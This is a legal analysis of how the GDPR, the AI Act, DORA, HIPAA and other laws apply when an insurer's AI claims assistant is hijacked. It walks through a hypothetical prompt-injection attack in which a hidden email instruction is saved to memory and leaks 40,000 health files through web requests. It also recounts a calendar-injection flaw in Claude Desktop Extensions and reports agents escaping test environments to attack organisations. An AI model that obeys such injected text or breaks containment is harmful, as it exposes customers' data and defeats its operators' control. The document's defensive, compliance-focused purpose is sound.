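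This account comes from the organisation that reported the breach, and AEPD still had to analyse it. Pérez Bes cautions that one notification does not establish "a statistical trend" (quoted in English in Markovic, 2026, *Spain reports first data breach involving autonomous AI agent*). For comparison, AEPD received 4,494 breach notifications in the 12 months to June (AEPD, 2026). The single notification also does not show how often companies' own agents leak data, since it concerns a different kind of attack.

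Pérez Bes nevertheless draws lessons that apply to the insurer. *Spain logs its first data breach by an AI agent* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he wants organisations' risk analyses to explicitly cover attacks that use AI, because a general reference to phishing or unauthorised access is not enough. He also warns that response procedures designed for manual attacks may be too slow. By the same reasoning, the insurer's risk analysis should specifically cover instructions hidden in emails.

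The GDPR's duties don't depend on whose agent was involved. Like the insurer, the Spanish organisation may have to prove that its security was appropriate. It would have to explain how the attacker logged in and why the application had an exploitable flaw, whereas the insurer would have to explain why an assistant with access to health records could read a stranger's email and then open a web address the stranger chose.

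## Duties under AI, product and sector law

When the claims assistant leaks Ms Keller's diagnosis, the GDPR applies because the diagnosis is personal data. Other laws may apply because of the assistant's purpose, how the vendor supplies it or what kind of company uses it.

| Law | Whom it binds | What brings a system under it | The claims assistant in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Providers and deployers of AI systems | The system's intended purpose | Probably outside, and the rules start only in December 2027 |
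| EU AI Act, rules on general-purpose models | Model developers | The model's abilities | The developer has duties, the insurer doesn't |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers, importers and distributors | Supplying software or a device that the customer runs | Outside if it runs in a browser |
| EU DORA | Financial firms and their most important technology suppliers | Use by a financial firm | Inside |
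| US HIPAA | Health insurers, healthcare providers and their contractors | Handling health data | Inside for American customers |
| US SEC rule | Companies with shares on the US market | A serious incident on systems the company uses | Inside, but only for disclosure |

### The AI Act's high-risk test

The AI Act binds providers and deployers. Providers develop an AI system or model and put it on the market under their own name, while deployers use a system in their work. The amended text also covers foreign providers that sell in the EU (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The vendor is the provider of the claims assistant, the model developer is the provider of the model, and the insurer is a deployer.

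Most of the EU AI Act's security rules for AI systems cover only high-risk ones. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or because its intended purpose is listed in Annex III. The list includes risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance, but it doesn't mention insurance claims.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) give claims management in health insurance as an example of a use that Annex III doesn't list as high-risk. A system that checks whether a claim is valid or calculates the payout doesn't assess a person's risk or set a premium. The Commission accepts that the result may still affect what customers get from their insurance.

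A refused claim could easily hurt Keller more than a higher premium. According to its preamble, the Act lists insurance because of the serious effects on people's health and livelihood, and a refusal to pay for treatment can have the same effects. But the insurance entry mentions only risk assessment and pricing, so the Commission's reading is closer to the wording. The Commission's guidelines are still a draft and wouldn't bind a court even once final.

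The assistant could become high-risk without any change to its code. Under the draft guidelines, risk assessment includes decisions to revoke cover or change a policy's terms, and one such purpose is enough to make a system high-risk, whatever else it does. For example, an underwriter, who decides on cover and premiums, might start asking the assistant whether Keller's physiotherapy is a reason to exclude back problems from her policy. If the vendor sold the assistant only for claims, Article 25 could make the insurer its provider, with a provider's duties, because the insurer had given it a high-risk purpose.

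### Article 15 and prompt injection

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. They must withstand outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, providers must address poisoned training data, tampered pre-trained components, inputs designed to make the model make mistakes, confidentiality attacks and model flaws.

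This list doesn't name prompt injection. The closest entry is the one on inputs, which the Act also calls adversarial examples. Researchers often use that term for images altered to fool a classifier, but an email that makes an assistant open a stranger's web address also fits the wording. The entry on confidentiality attacks fits less well, because the term usually refers to extracting training data from a model, and Keller's diagnosis was only in the prompt.

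The list isn't exhaustive, so an attack can fall under the general requirement without fitting any of these labels. A stranger who makes the assistant look up a diagnosis for him is altering its use, which the requirement covers. The requirement also covers flaws in conventional software, such as SearchLeak, because it applies to the whole system and not just the model.

Article 15 requires measures appropriate to the circumstances and the risks, not immunity to attack, and it leaves open how low an attack success rate must be. Technical standards should eventually supply that detail, but the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research service briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed two deadlines in 2025. They have published only one of the standards so far, on quality management.

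Deployers of high-risk systems have lighter duties than providers under Article 26. They must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, and keep the logs they control for at least six months. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must tell the provider and stop using it. The rule on logs would help an insurer that discovers a malicious email only weeks later.

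These duties don't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for systems on the Annex III list, partly because standards were late. Systems already on the market or in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, though special rules apply to public authorities.

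An insurer that introduces a pricing agent in November 2027 might therefore use it for years without having to meet Article 15. It is unclear whether a new underlying model counts as a significant change in design, and vendors change models often. For the claims assistant, the insurer's main duty under the AI Act today is to help its staff learn about AI, a requirement that the Omnibus softened.

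### Developers of general-purpose models

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. These models include the language models that run agents. The Act presumes that such a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a threshold that leading models passed some time ago.

Article 55 requires developers of these models to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, and to assess and reduce systemic risks. Developers must also report serious incidents and protect the model and its infrastructure from attack. That last duty is mainly meant to stop people from stealing or tampering with the model, so it does little for Keller's file.

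Whether prompt injection is a systemic risk is debatable. The Act reserves the term for risks that can spread widely and have a significant effect on the EU market or society, so one leaked diagnosis clearly doesn't qualify. But thousands of companies may connect the same model to their data, and an email that works against one may work against many. Much of the damage also depends on permissions that the model developer doesn't set, which weakens the case for calling it systemic. The EU's code of practice for these developers singles out four risks: loss of control over AI, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Prompt injection isn't on the list, but it could contribute to some of these risks.

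Article 53 may be more useful to the insurer. It requires developers to give companies that build on their models enough information to understand what the models can and can't do. A vendor could use it to ask for results on indirect injection, though the Act doesn't specify which tests a developer must run or what score is good enough. No harmonised standard exists for general-purpose models either, and according to the European Parliament, the Commission hasn't requested one.

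The Omnibus also divided supervision, so two agents with the same flaw could have different supervisors. With some exceptions, the Commission's AI Office alone supervises AI systems whose maker also developed the underlying model. An AI company that sells an office agent built on its own model would normally answer to the AI Office, while the insurer's vendor, which uses another company's model, would answer to a national authority.

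### The planned investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic

The AI Office has had enforcement powers over developers of general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December or slip to January. So far the Commission has only requested information and is assessing the replies.

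The cases concern agents that left test environments in the summer. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Anthropic said its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) noted in October that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these events. The Act exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. An agent that escapes onto the live internet has reached the real world, but its developer didn't plan a test there. Stanciuc also reports an argument that the events could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

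In these cases, the developers were running their own agents and the victims were outside organisations. At the insurer, a stranger would take control of an agent deployed by a developer's customer, and the victims would be the people whose data that customer held. A finding that OpenAI or Anthropic had poorly assessed its models' risks wouldn't decide who is responsible when an email makes the claims assistant act against Keller. It could still help the insurer indirectly if it led developers to contain their agents better, because the third ReLeak attack also relied on an isolated environment that failed to block outgoing traffic.

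### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of connected hardware and software, imposes requirements on manufacturers, importers and distributors, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act European Commission finalises guidance*. The insurer is none of these, so any duties under the Act fall on the vendor.

The vendor's duties depend on how it supplies the assistant. Under the Commission's July 2026 guidance, quoted by the law firm Lewis Silkin, software that "executes remotely and is merely accessed by the user" isn't a covered product on that basis alone. Websites aren't covered either, so the Act doesn't normally apply if claims handlers open the assistant in a browser.

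If the vendor supplies a program to install, the program is a product under the EU Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), and some of the vendor's cloud service counts as part of it. Schutzwerk's *The new CRA guidance in practice* sets out three conditions for this. The service must process data remotely, the product must need the service for at least one function, and the manufacturer must have developed the service or taken responsibility for its development.

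Under the third condition, the Act could cover only part of an agent. The insurer's vendor wrote the program that runs the agent's loop, so the Act would cover the hosted part of that program. It probably wouldn't cover the language model, because another company developed the model and sells access to many customers. If an AI company sold an installed agent built on its own model, the Act would probably cover both parts. Even if the Act didn't cover the model, the insurer's vendor would have to consider it, because the vendor must assess the risks to its product as a whole.

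The main requirements apply from December 11, 2027. Products will need secure default settings, protection against unauthorised access and a limited attack surface. They must also have no known exploitable vulnerabilities when they go on the market. This last requirement is difficult for an agent to meet because it is well known in the field that its model may follow injected commands.

The Act links these requirements to a risk assessment, and Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) reports that the Commission accepts some remaining risk. But if the available measures aren't enough, a manufacturer may have to change the product's design, functions or purpose. For an agent that reads strangers' email, this could mean removing its web tool. The manufacturer also can't base its assessment on its own risk tolerance or on cost. The GDPR is more lenient here, because it lets a company weigh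 the cost of security measures.

Under the guidance, according to Orrick, manufacturers must also review whether new threats call for different tests, rather than mechanically repeat the same ones. A vendor that only ran AgentDojo's fixed attacks every quarter would probably not meet this requirement.

Since September 11, 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents to national response teams and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA. ENISA's reporting platform opened the same day, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026). The duty also covers products placed on the market before the Act's main requirements take effect.

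The Act's definition of a vulnerability includes a "susceptibility" that an attacker can exploit, which fits a model's tendency to obey injected commands. A vulnerability is "actively exploited" when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it without the system owner's permission. A researcher's demonstration on a test account therefore wouldn't trigger a report, but a theft from the insurer could.

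It is less clear what the vendor would report. If a thief used a gap in the link filter, that gap is an ordinary vulnerability that the vendor can fix. If the model followed commands in a cleverly worded email, the vulnerability might be that particular wording, in which case every paraphrase would count as a new one. It might also be the model's general tendency to follow commands, which the vendor could never report as fully fixed.

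### DORA and financial firms

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to EU financial firms since January 17, 2025. It covers insurers, except for some small ones, and all the technology they rely on, so it applies to the claims assistant whether or not the assistant is high-risk or even counts as AI.

Under DORA, the insurer's board is responsible for managing technology risk. The insurer has to keep an inventory of its systems, detect unusual activity, and test systems that support critical or important functions at least once a year. It also has to limit access to data and systems to what approved activities require. The assistant's access to every customer file is hard to reconcile with that limit. The insurer also couldn't inventory or test agents that employees had built without telling the security team.

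DORA gives the insurer more leverage over the vendor. The insurer remains fully responsible for its own compliance when it buys technology, but its contracts must cover matters such as where the supplier processes data, how it protects the data and how it helps after an incident. If the service supports a critical or important function, as claims handling probably does, the insurer also needs rights to inspect and audit the supplier, and the contract must set conditions for subcontracting. Those conditions would apply to the vendor's use of another company's model.

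Suppliers of such services must also give notice of developments that could materially affect their ability to meet agreed service levels. This could help with silent model updates, but if the agreed levels cover only speed and uptime, a model that has become easier to hijack still meets them. The insurer could add a set of injection tests to the agreed levels.

Under DORA, EU financial supervisors directly oversee suppliers that they designate as critical to the financial sector. Their first list, from November 2025, had 19 companies, including Microsoft, Google Cloud and Amazon Web Services, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. A large cloud company may therefore be under direct oversight for a service that includes an agent, while an independent model developer is subject to DORA only through its customers' contracts.

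### US rules on health data and disclosure

HIPAA, the US law on health information, binds health insurers, most healthcare providers and the contractors that handle health data for them. If the assistant also serves the insurer's American customers, the vendor and the model developer that hosts the model are normally such contractors, with security duties of their own. The insurer then needs a suitable contract with the vendor, and the vendor needs one with the developer.

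HIPAA's Security Rule requires reasonable and appropriate safeguards for electronic health data and a thorough analysis of the risks to that data. Its access controls apply to "software programs" as well as people, so an agent needs its own justified access, even though the rule predates language models. The insurer must also be able to record and examine activity in systems that hold health data. HIPAA's Privacy Rule generally limits the use of health data to the minimum necessary. In January 2025, the US health department proposed more specific security duties and wrote that a risk analysis should cover AI tools with access to health data.

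The insurer can reasonably anticipate prompt injection against its assistant, so a HIPAA risk analysis that omits this threat would be incomplete. The vulnerability isn't automatically a HIPAA violation.

After an attack, HIPAA is stricter than the GDPR in one respect. If someone obtains, sees or uses health data in a way the Privacy Rule doesn't permit, this normally counts as a breach unless the company can show a low probability that the data were compromised. In assessing this, the company has to consider how sensitive the data are, who received them, whether anyone actually acquired or viewed them, and how far it has reduced the risk.

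This presumption matters if the assistant opens Keller's file for a stranger but a network rule stops the diagnosis from leaving. That is probably not a breach under the GDPR, but the answer is less certain under HIPAA. The health department considers health data acquired when ransomware encrypts them, because the attacker has taken control of the data. By analogy, an attacker who makes an agent open a file might have gained impermissible access. The insurer could probably still show a low probability of compromise if it could prove from its logs that the request never left, but it would struggle without such logs.

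The SEC, the US securities regulator, adopted its rule on cyber incidents in 2023. US-listed companies must disclose material incidents, meaning those a reasonable investor would probably consider important, and describe each year how they manage cyber risks. Foreign companies with US-traded shares have a similar annual duty, but generally report incidents to the SEC only if they have disclosed them elsewhere. The rule sets no security standard. In May 2025, banking associations petitioned the SEC to withdraw the incident-reporting requirement, arguing among other things that attackers exploit early disclosures.

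An attack through the assistant can count as an incident even though the assistant runs on the vendor's computers, because the rule covers systems a company uses as well as those it owns. The theft of Keller's diagnosis alone would hardly be material to investors, however serious it is for her, but the theft of 40,000 files could be. Related incidents can also count together, so thefts of one file a week could together be material. A flaw that nobody has exploited isn't an incident, though the insurer may have to consider it when describing its cyber risks.

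### When coverage depends on classification

DORA and HIPAA, like the GDPR, apply to the claims assistant because of who uses it and what data it handles. The AI Act's high-risk rules and the Cyber Resilience Act depend on how the system is classified, and the categories have little to do with how easily an outsider could steal data through the system. A pricing tool that reads only forms from the insurer's own staff will be high-risk, whereas the claims assistant, which reads strangers' emails and opens health records, probably won't be. Moving the assistant from a browser to an installed program could bring it under the Cyber Resilience Act even if its model, permissions and inbox stayed the same.

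There is a reasonable case for not classifying every agent with access to personal data as high-risk. The high-risk list mainly covers decisions that can seriously affect people's lives, and other laws already protect personal data. A broader classification would cover a large share of office software and require companies to prove the same security measures under several laws.

But the laws that already apply to the assistant place most duties on the insurer, which can't retrain the model or fix the vendor's code. As processors of health data, the vendor and the developer must keep their own handling of it secure. The laws don't clearly require them to make a hosted agent resist malicious emails to any particular degree, and one customer may reject a test score that another accepts. Product law could set a common minimum for everyone who sells such agents, but for an assistant that runs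 in a browser and only handles claims, the insurer has to negotiate that minimum itself.

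## One flaw under several sets of duties

Suppose that on Monday, October 12, 2026, an email about a lost invoice reaches the insurer's claims mailbox. That afternoon a claims handler asks the assistant a question, and its search adds the email to the prompt. The email contains a hidden instruction, which the assistant saves in its long-term memory. From then on, whenever the handler asks a question, the assistant also opens more customer files and requests web addresses on the sender's site that contain the customers' names, policy numbers and diagnoses. Each address holds data on about 40 customers, so about 1,000 requests are enough to cover all 40,000 files that the handler is allowed to open. The assistant sends the last request on Friday, October 23. The handler notices nothing, because the assistant still answers her questions normally.

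At 9 a.m. on Monday, November 16, a security researcher writes to tell the insurer that she has found the records on an unprotected server. She includes three of them as proof, including Ms Keller's. By 2 p.m. the security team has matched the three to the customer database, and at 4 p.m. the insurer classifies the incident as major under DORA. On Wednesday its board decides that the incident is material to investors.

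The example needs a few more assumptions. The insurer is listed in New York and reports to the SEC as a US company. A subsidiary in the EU insures its European customers. Of the 40,000 people, 28,000 live in the EU and 12,000 in the US.

### What is due, and when

| Latest time | Duty | What starts the clock | What the insurer has to know by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mon., Nov. 16, 8 p.m. | DORA: first notice to the financial supervisor | Classifying the incident as major (4 hours) | What happened, when it came to light and why it is major |
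| Thu., Nov. 19, 2 p.m. | GDPR: notice to the data protection regulator | Becoming aware of the breach (72 hours) | Rough numbers, likely consequences and the response so far |
| Thu., Nov. 19, 8 p.m. | DORA: intermediate report | Sending the first notice (72 hours) | Type of attack, effects and state of recovery |
| Without undue delay | GDPR: notice to the EU customers | Finding a likely high risk to them | Whom to tell and how they can protect themselves |
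| Tue., Nov. 24 | SEC: Form 8-K, a public filing | Deciding that the incident is material (4 business days) | Nature, scope, timing and likely effect on the company |
| Mon., Dec. 21, noon | DORA: final report | Sending the intermediate report (one month, extended past a weekend) | Root cause, remedy and cost |
| Fri., Jan. 15, 2027 | HIPAA: notice to US customers, the health department and the media | Discovering the breach (60 days) | What happened, which data leaked and what customers should do |

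DORA's first deadline is the tightest, at four hours after the insurer classifies the incident as major. Classifying slowly gains little time, because the first notice is normally due within 24 hours of the insurer becoming aware of the incident. Claims handling is a critical service here, so a malicious intrusion that could lead to data loss is enough to make the incident major. The incident also meets two other criteria that are together enough, because it damaged the confidentiality of data and affected customers in at least two EU countries. It would therefore be major even if the stranger's actions didn't count as an intrusion because they never logged in to anything.

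The GDPR's 72 hours start at 2 p.m., when the insurer is reasonably certain that the records are genuine. By Thursday it may know little more than the researcher's count and the three matching records, but that is enough for a first notice.

HIPAA treats a breach as discovered on the first day the company knew of it or would have known with reasonable diligence. If the health department decided that a diligent insurer would have noticed the odd web traffic on October 13, the deadline would have been December 12. Notice is due without unreasonable delay, and 60 days is the outer limit. An insurer that used all 60 days would be notifying its American customers in January of a breach that investors had read about in November. US states have their own deadlines, and New York's financial regulator requires notice within 72 hours.

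The SEC's deadline depends on the company's judgement of whether the incident is material, which it must make without unreasonable delay. Morrison Foerster's *Communicating with the SEC When Your Organization Suffers a Cybersecurity Incident* gives the four-business-day limit and the required contents. A company that considers an incident immaterial can still disclose it voluntarily under another heading of the form, as Upbound Group did in 2026 according to *Cybersecurity Incidents*, a guide to these filings. The guide also lists River Financial, which filed on June 25, 2026 and then amended its account three times. The insurer should expect to amend its filing too, since it will probably not know by November 24 how the email got into the assistant's memory.

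The insurer does not have to file an additional report under the AI Act, because the claims assistant is probably not high-risk and the high-risk duties start only in December 2027. If those duties applied, the vendor, as provider, would have at most 15 days to report a serious incident. Under the Commission's draft guidance, a company using the system should tell the provider within 24 hours, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). If the insurer told the vendor on November 17, the vendor's report would be due by December 2.

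Even then, it is unclear whether the leak would count as a serious incident. Serious incidents include infringements of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, but the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) limits this to significant interference on a large scale. Exposing 28,000 people's diagnoses seems serious enough, since privacy is a fundamental right, but a vendor could disagree because the draft's examples concern discrimination and mistaken identification. If the model poses systemic risk, its developer already has a separate duty to report serious incidents to the AI Office.

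The further deadlines in the Cyber Resilience Act normally don't apply to the vendor, because the insurer's handlers use the assistant in a browser. If the assistant were supplied as an installed program, the vendor would owe an early warning within 24 hours of learning that someone had exploited a vulnerability, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of having a fix.

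### Proposed changes

The GDPR deadline may soon be longer. *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the EU member states want to give companies 96 hours to report a breach, and to require a report only if the breach is likely to pose a high risk to people. The insurer would then have until 2 p.m. on Friday, November 20. It would still have to report this leak, but perhaps not one in which the assistant showed Keller's file to a trustworthy colleague.

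None of this is law yet. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects the European Parliament to settle its position in February, after which it has to negotiate with the member states. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the member states' text. The data protection authorities are less of an obstacle on this point, because their joint opinion in February 2026 supported both the longer period and the higher threshold, according to Bright Defense's *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline*.

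The Commission also proposed a single EU portal for incident reports. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework* describes the principle as "report once, share many". The member states prefer one entry point per country. Either version would spare the insurer some repeated data entry and make it easier to give every EU authority consistent information. But a shared portal wouldn't by itself align the reporting deadlines, and the insurer would still have to send DORA's first notice within hours.

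In the US, five trade associations asked the SEC in April 2026 to abolish or narrow its incident rule (Gharia, 2026, *Cybersecurity-Focused Regulation S-K Joint Trades Comment Letter*). River Financial filed in June under the existing rule.

### Maximum fines

EU fines for large companies are usually a share of annual worldwide turnover. Under the GDPR, this means the turnover of the whole group, so the size of the European subsidiary doesn't set the limit. For a group with a turnover of €5 billion, the maximums are:

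| Infringement | Limit, whichever is higher | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR duties on security, design, contracts, notification and impact assessment | €10 million or 2% | €100 million |
| GDPR basic principles, including integrity and confidentiality | €20 million or 4% | €200 million |
| AI Act duties for high-risk systems (not applicable here) | €15 million or 3% | €150 million |

The same weak security can infringe both Article 32, in the first row, and the principle of integrity and confidentiality, in the second. If the regulator also finds that the insurer designed the system badly and never assessed its impact, the four separate maximums would add up to €500 million. But under Article 83(3), if a company infringes several provisions through the same or linked processing operations, the total fine can't exceed the maximum for the gravest infringement, which is €200 million here. The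 European Data Protection Board reads this as a limit on the total only, so each further infringement can still raise the fine until it reaches €200 million.

It is less clear whether the cap covers a late notification. The insurer could argue that it does, because the delay is linked to the same leak. A regulator could answer that missing a deadline in November is separate conduct from running an unsafe assistant in October, which would add as much as €100 million.

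Fines are usually far below the maximum, and a regulator can impose one only for an intentional or negligent infringement. In December 2024 the Irish regulator fined Meta €251 million over a breach that affected about 29 million Facebook accounts. Of that, €240 million was for poor design and the rest was for failings in the notification and records. The total was roughly 0.2% of Meta's annual turnover, and the same share of the insurer's turnover would be about €10 million. One case is a weak basis for a forecast, though, and diagnoses are more sensitive than most of the data exposed in the Facebook breach.

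DORA leaves fines for financial firms to national law. HIPAA penalties don't depend on turnover, and the highest tier is capped at about $2.2 million a year for violations of the same provision. SEC penalties have no turnover-based limit either. For a company of this size, the largest known exposure is under the GDPR.

### Two regulators and the same facts

The financial supervisor may still be able to fine the insurer after the data protection regulator has fined it for the same leak. EU law protects companies from a second punishment for the same facts, but with exceptions, which the EU Court of Justice explained on March 22, 2022 in case C-117/20, *bpost*.

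The Belgian postal company bpost changed its discounts for bulk mail. The postal regulator fined it €2.3 million in 2011 for discriminating between customers, but a court later annulled that decision. In 2012 the competition authority fined bpost about €37.4 million for abusing its dominant position with the same discounts. Bpost asked the courts to cancel this second fine.

The rule against double punishment applies if there is already a final decision and the second case concerns the same material facts, even if the second authority relies on a different law. The Court nevertheless allowed a second case if both laws pursue legitimate, complementary aims and three further conditions hold. Clear rules must let the company foresee that both authorities may act and that they will coordinate. The authorities must actually coordinate and act within a short time of each other. The combined penalties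 must match the seriousness of the offence.

Both authorities might object to the same facts at the insurer, that the assistant could open every file and any website. The GDPR protects people's data and DORA protects the stability of financial firms, so two cases could well be complementary. But if the financial supervisor waited three years and then ignored the first fine, the insurer would have a good defence. That defence wouldn't cover the missed deadlines, because failing to notify one authority is a different fact from failing to notify the other. The EU rule also doesn't bind American regulators.

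The European Parliament and Council addressed the same concern in July's amendments to the AI Act, urging authorities in the preamble to avoid overlaps and divergent enforcement. A preamble helps in interpreting the law but doesn't give the insurer a right to a single case.

### Who could have stopped it

| | Prevent | Detect | Fix | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Train the model to ignore the email's commands | Notice the pattern in prompts, if its contracts allow it to look | Retrain the model | Secure the data it hosts; meet the AI Act's rules for models |
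| Product vendor | Keep text from emails out of long-term memory; block unknown addresses | Notice unusual tool calls | Change the software | Secure its processing; tell the insurer about breaches |
| Insurer | Remove the web tool; limit access to the current claim | Notice 1,000 requests to an unknown website | Switch off the tool and clear the memory | Prove that its security was appropriate; send nearly all the notices |

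It seems fair that most duties in this incident fall on the insurer, which could have removed the web tool for almost nothing. It also had the best chance of noticing the requests, since its staff had no reason to contact that website 1,000 times.

The vendor also bears considerable blame. An assistant that lets a stranger's email write to its long-term memory has a design fault that the insurer probably couldn't see or correct. The developer could have made the attack less likely to succeed, but it didn't know that the assistant had a web tool it hardly needed or that one handler could open 40,000 files. If the flaw had been like EchoLeak, the Copilot flaw that no administrator's setting could have prevented, the vendor would deserve most of the blame, but the insurer would still owe almost every notice in the timetable.

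Keller doesn't have to work out these shares. Under Article 82 of the GDPR, she can claim all her compensation from any controller or processor that is responsible for some of the harm, and the companies then divide the cost among themselves. A processor is liable only if it broke its own duties under the GDPR or departed from the controller's lawful instructions. The vendor would therefore dispute whether its memory design was a security failure, and the developer would dispute whether a susceptible model is one.

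### The Claude Desktop Extensions dispute

A vendor may decide that a reported flaw isn't its responsibility to fix. In February 2026 the security company LayerX published an attack on Claude Desktop Extensions, add-ons that connect Anthropic's desktop assistant to other programs. The Decoder's *AI agents face an uncomfortable truth* reports LayerX's estimate that the flaw affected more than 10,000 active users and 50 extensions. The attacker put instructions into a calendar event. When the user asked Claude to check the latest events and "take care of it", Claude read the instructions and used another extension to run the attacker's code on the user's computer.

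LayerX's *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* rates the flaw 10 out of 10 for severity. It mainly objects that Claude let text from a low-risk source (a calendar) trigger a high-risk action (running code). The extensions also ran with the user's full privileges on the computer, so a successful attacker could do almost anything the user could.

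Anthropic declined to fix the flaw, saying that it "falls outside our current threat model", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix*. A threat model is a company's list of the attacks its product is meant to withstand. Anthropic argued that the extensions are a local tool and that users choose which ones to install and what to permit, as they do with any other software on their computers.

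CSO Online's *Anthropic’s DXT poses “critical RCE vulnerability” by running with full system privileges* (2026) notes that nobody disputed the facts. The argument was about whether the AI company should ship a secure product or the customer's security chief should configure it securely. Anthropic's position is reasonable for any single extension, because someone who installs a program that runs code can be expected to know that it does. It is weaker for combinations, because a user who adds a calendar and a code runner on different days has agreed to each but may never have considered that a stranger's invitation could now reach the code runner through the calendar. Anthropic is better placed than the user to foresee this.

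LayerX sells protection against this kind of attack, so its severity score deserves some caution. The score also gives little indication of how many of the 10,000 users had a dangerous combination installed.

If the insurer's staff used such extensions, Anthropic's refusal would not reduce the insurer's duties and would probably make them harder to meet. Once the flaw was public, the insurer couldn't call an attack unforeseeable, and it couldn't wait for a patch. It would have to remove the risky extensions, isolate the computers or stop using the product. A buyer can therefore learn more from a vendor's threat model than from its promise to fix vulnerabilities, since the promise may cover only flaws that the vendor agrees to call vulnerabilities.

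### Contracts and insurance

The insurer keeps its duties whatever its contract with the vendor says, but the contract can give it what it needs to fulfil them. A clause that gives the vendor 72 hours to report a breach is of little use to an insurer that may have to notify its supervisor within a few hours. The insurer needs a phone call within hours, access to the logs and a contact who can read them. It should also ask for notice of model changes and an agreed way to handle flaws that the vendor considers outside its threat model.

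Contracts can also divide the cost. If the 28,000 EU customers each received €500 in compensation (an invented figure), the insurer would owe €14 million. If its contract with the vendor capped the vendor's liability at one year's fees of €1 million, the insurer would bear at least €13 million even if the vendor were entirely at fault.

Depending on the policy, insurance may pay for investigators, letters to customers and compensation. Some countries don't allow it to pay fines. The insurer should check whether its policy excludes losses caused by AI, and whether "unauthorised access" covers an attack in which the intruder never logged in. An underwriter could reasonably ask why the agent needed the web tool.

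### Can one set of controls meet both kinds of risk?

Model-safety risk and regulatory risk seem to call for the same work, and a company would rather pay for it once. The case for a single set of controls runs as follows:

1. The same event causes both harms: an outsider's text makes the agent disclose data.
2. Controls that make this event rarer or smaller reduce both risks.
3. The laws mostly let a company choose its own measures, so it can choose those that work best for security.
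4. Records showing that the controls work will also satisfy regulators.
5. One set of controls is therefore enough.

The second premise is the strongest. If the assistant could open only the file the handler was working on, at thirty files a day, the attacker would have obtained about 300 files in ten working days instead of 40,000. The insurer would still have to report to its data protection regulator, but the incident would probably not be material to investors. If 90 of the 300 were Americans, the insurer would still have to write to them by January 15, but it could wait until March 1, 2027 to report to the health department and would not have to alert the media. A list of approved websites would have prevented any files from leaving, provided that none of the approved sites passed data on.

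The first premise holds for the October leak but leaves out much of both model risk and regulatory risk. If hidden text makes the assistant tell a handler that Keller's policy excludes physiotherapy, the model has failed her even though no data has leaked. The insurer can also break the law without any attack, for example by using the assistant without a proper contract with its vendor.

The third premise is harder to defend when the security measure itself collects personal data. An investigator would like a log of every prompt, tool call and answer. But such a log is a second copy of the customers' health data, often with fewer access controls than the original, and the GDPR requires the insurer to keep no more personal data than it needs, for no longer than it needs it.

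Suppose the insurer deletes full prompts after 30 days. On November 16 it would have only those from October 17 onwards, which cover the second week of the theft but not the October 12 request that started it. It could keep a smaller record for a year, showing which files the assistant opened, which email the search retrieved, which website the assistant contacted and how much data it sent. That record would identify the email, the website and the 40,000 customers without storing any diagnoses, though the list of files would still be personal data. The insurer could then send the email to a test copy of the assistant to find out how the attack worked. Keeping the smaller record seems a good compromise, but the insurer couldn't reproduce the attack this way if the attacker's text was on a web page that has since changed.

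A quick repair can also destroy evidence. The insurer will want to clear the assistant's memory within minutes, but it should save a copy first because the memory contains the attacker's instruction. For high-risk systems, the AI Act will require providers to inform the authorities before altering a system in a way that could affect a later investigation. The European Commission counts software updates and changes to log files as such alterations. A vendor that hosts its product for hundreds of customers may therefore have to notify the authorities before it patches the flaw, leaving its other customers exposed in the meantime.

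An insurer could limit the assistant to one file, remove every known way for data to leave, test the system and document the remaining risk. A court might well find these measures appropriate under the GDPR's security rules even if the model obeyed one malicious email in ten. Keller's data would be fairly safe from theft, but she could still lose a reimbursement because an attacker had influenced the assistant's answer. The GDPR's security rules give the insurer little reason to replace the model, but a team responsible for model-safety risk would have a good reason to do so.

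**A robust model in an unlawful deployment.** Suppose the model ignores every malicious email that testers can devise. The insurer has given it all 40,000 files without assessing the impact, and an underwriter uses it to search treatment emails for reasons to raise premiums. Nothing leaks, and the model does what its user wants. The insurer may still have infringed the GDPR's basic principles, for which the maximum fine is €200 million, the same as for the October leak. The fourth premise fails because a perfect test result is no evidence that the insurer was allowed to use the data this way.

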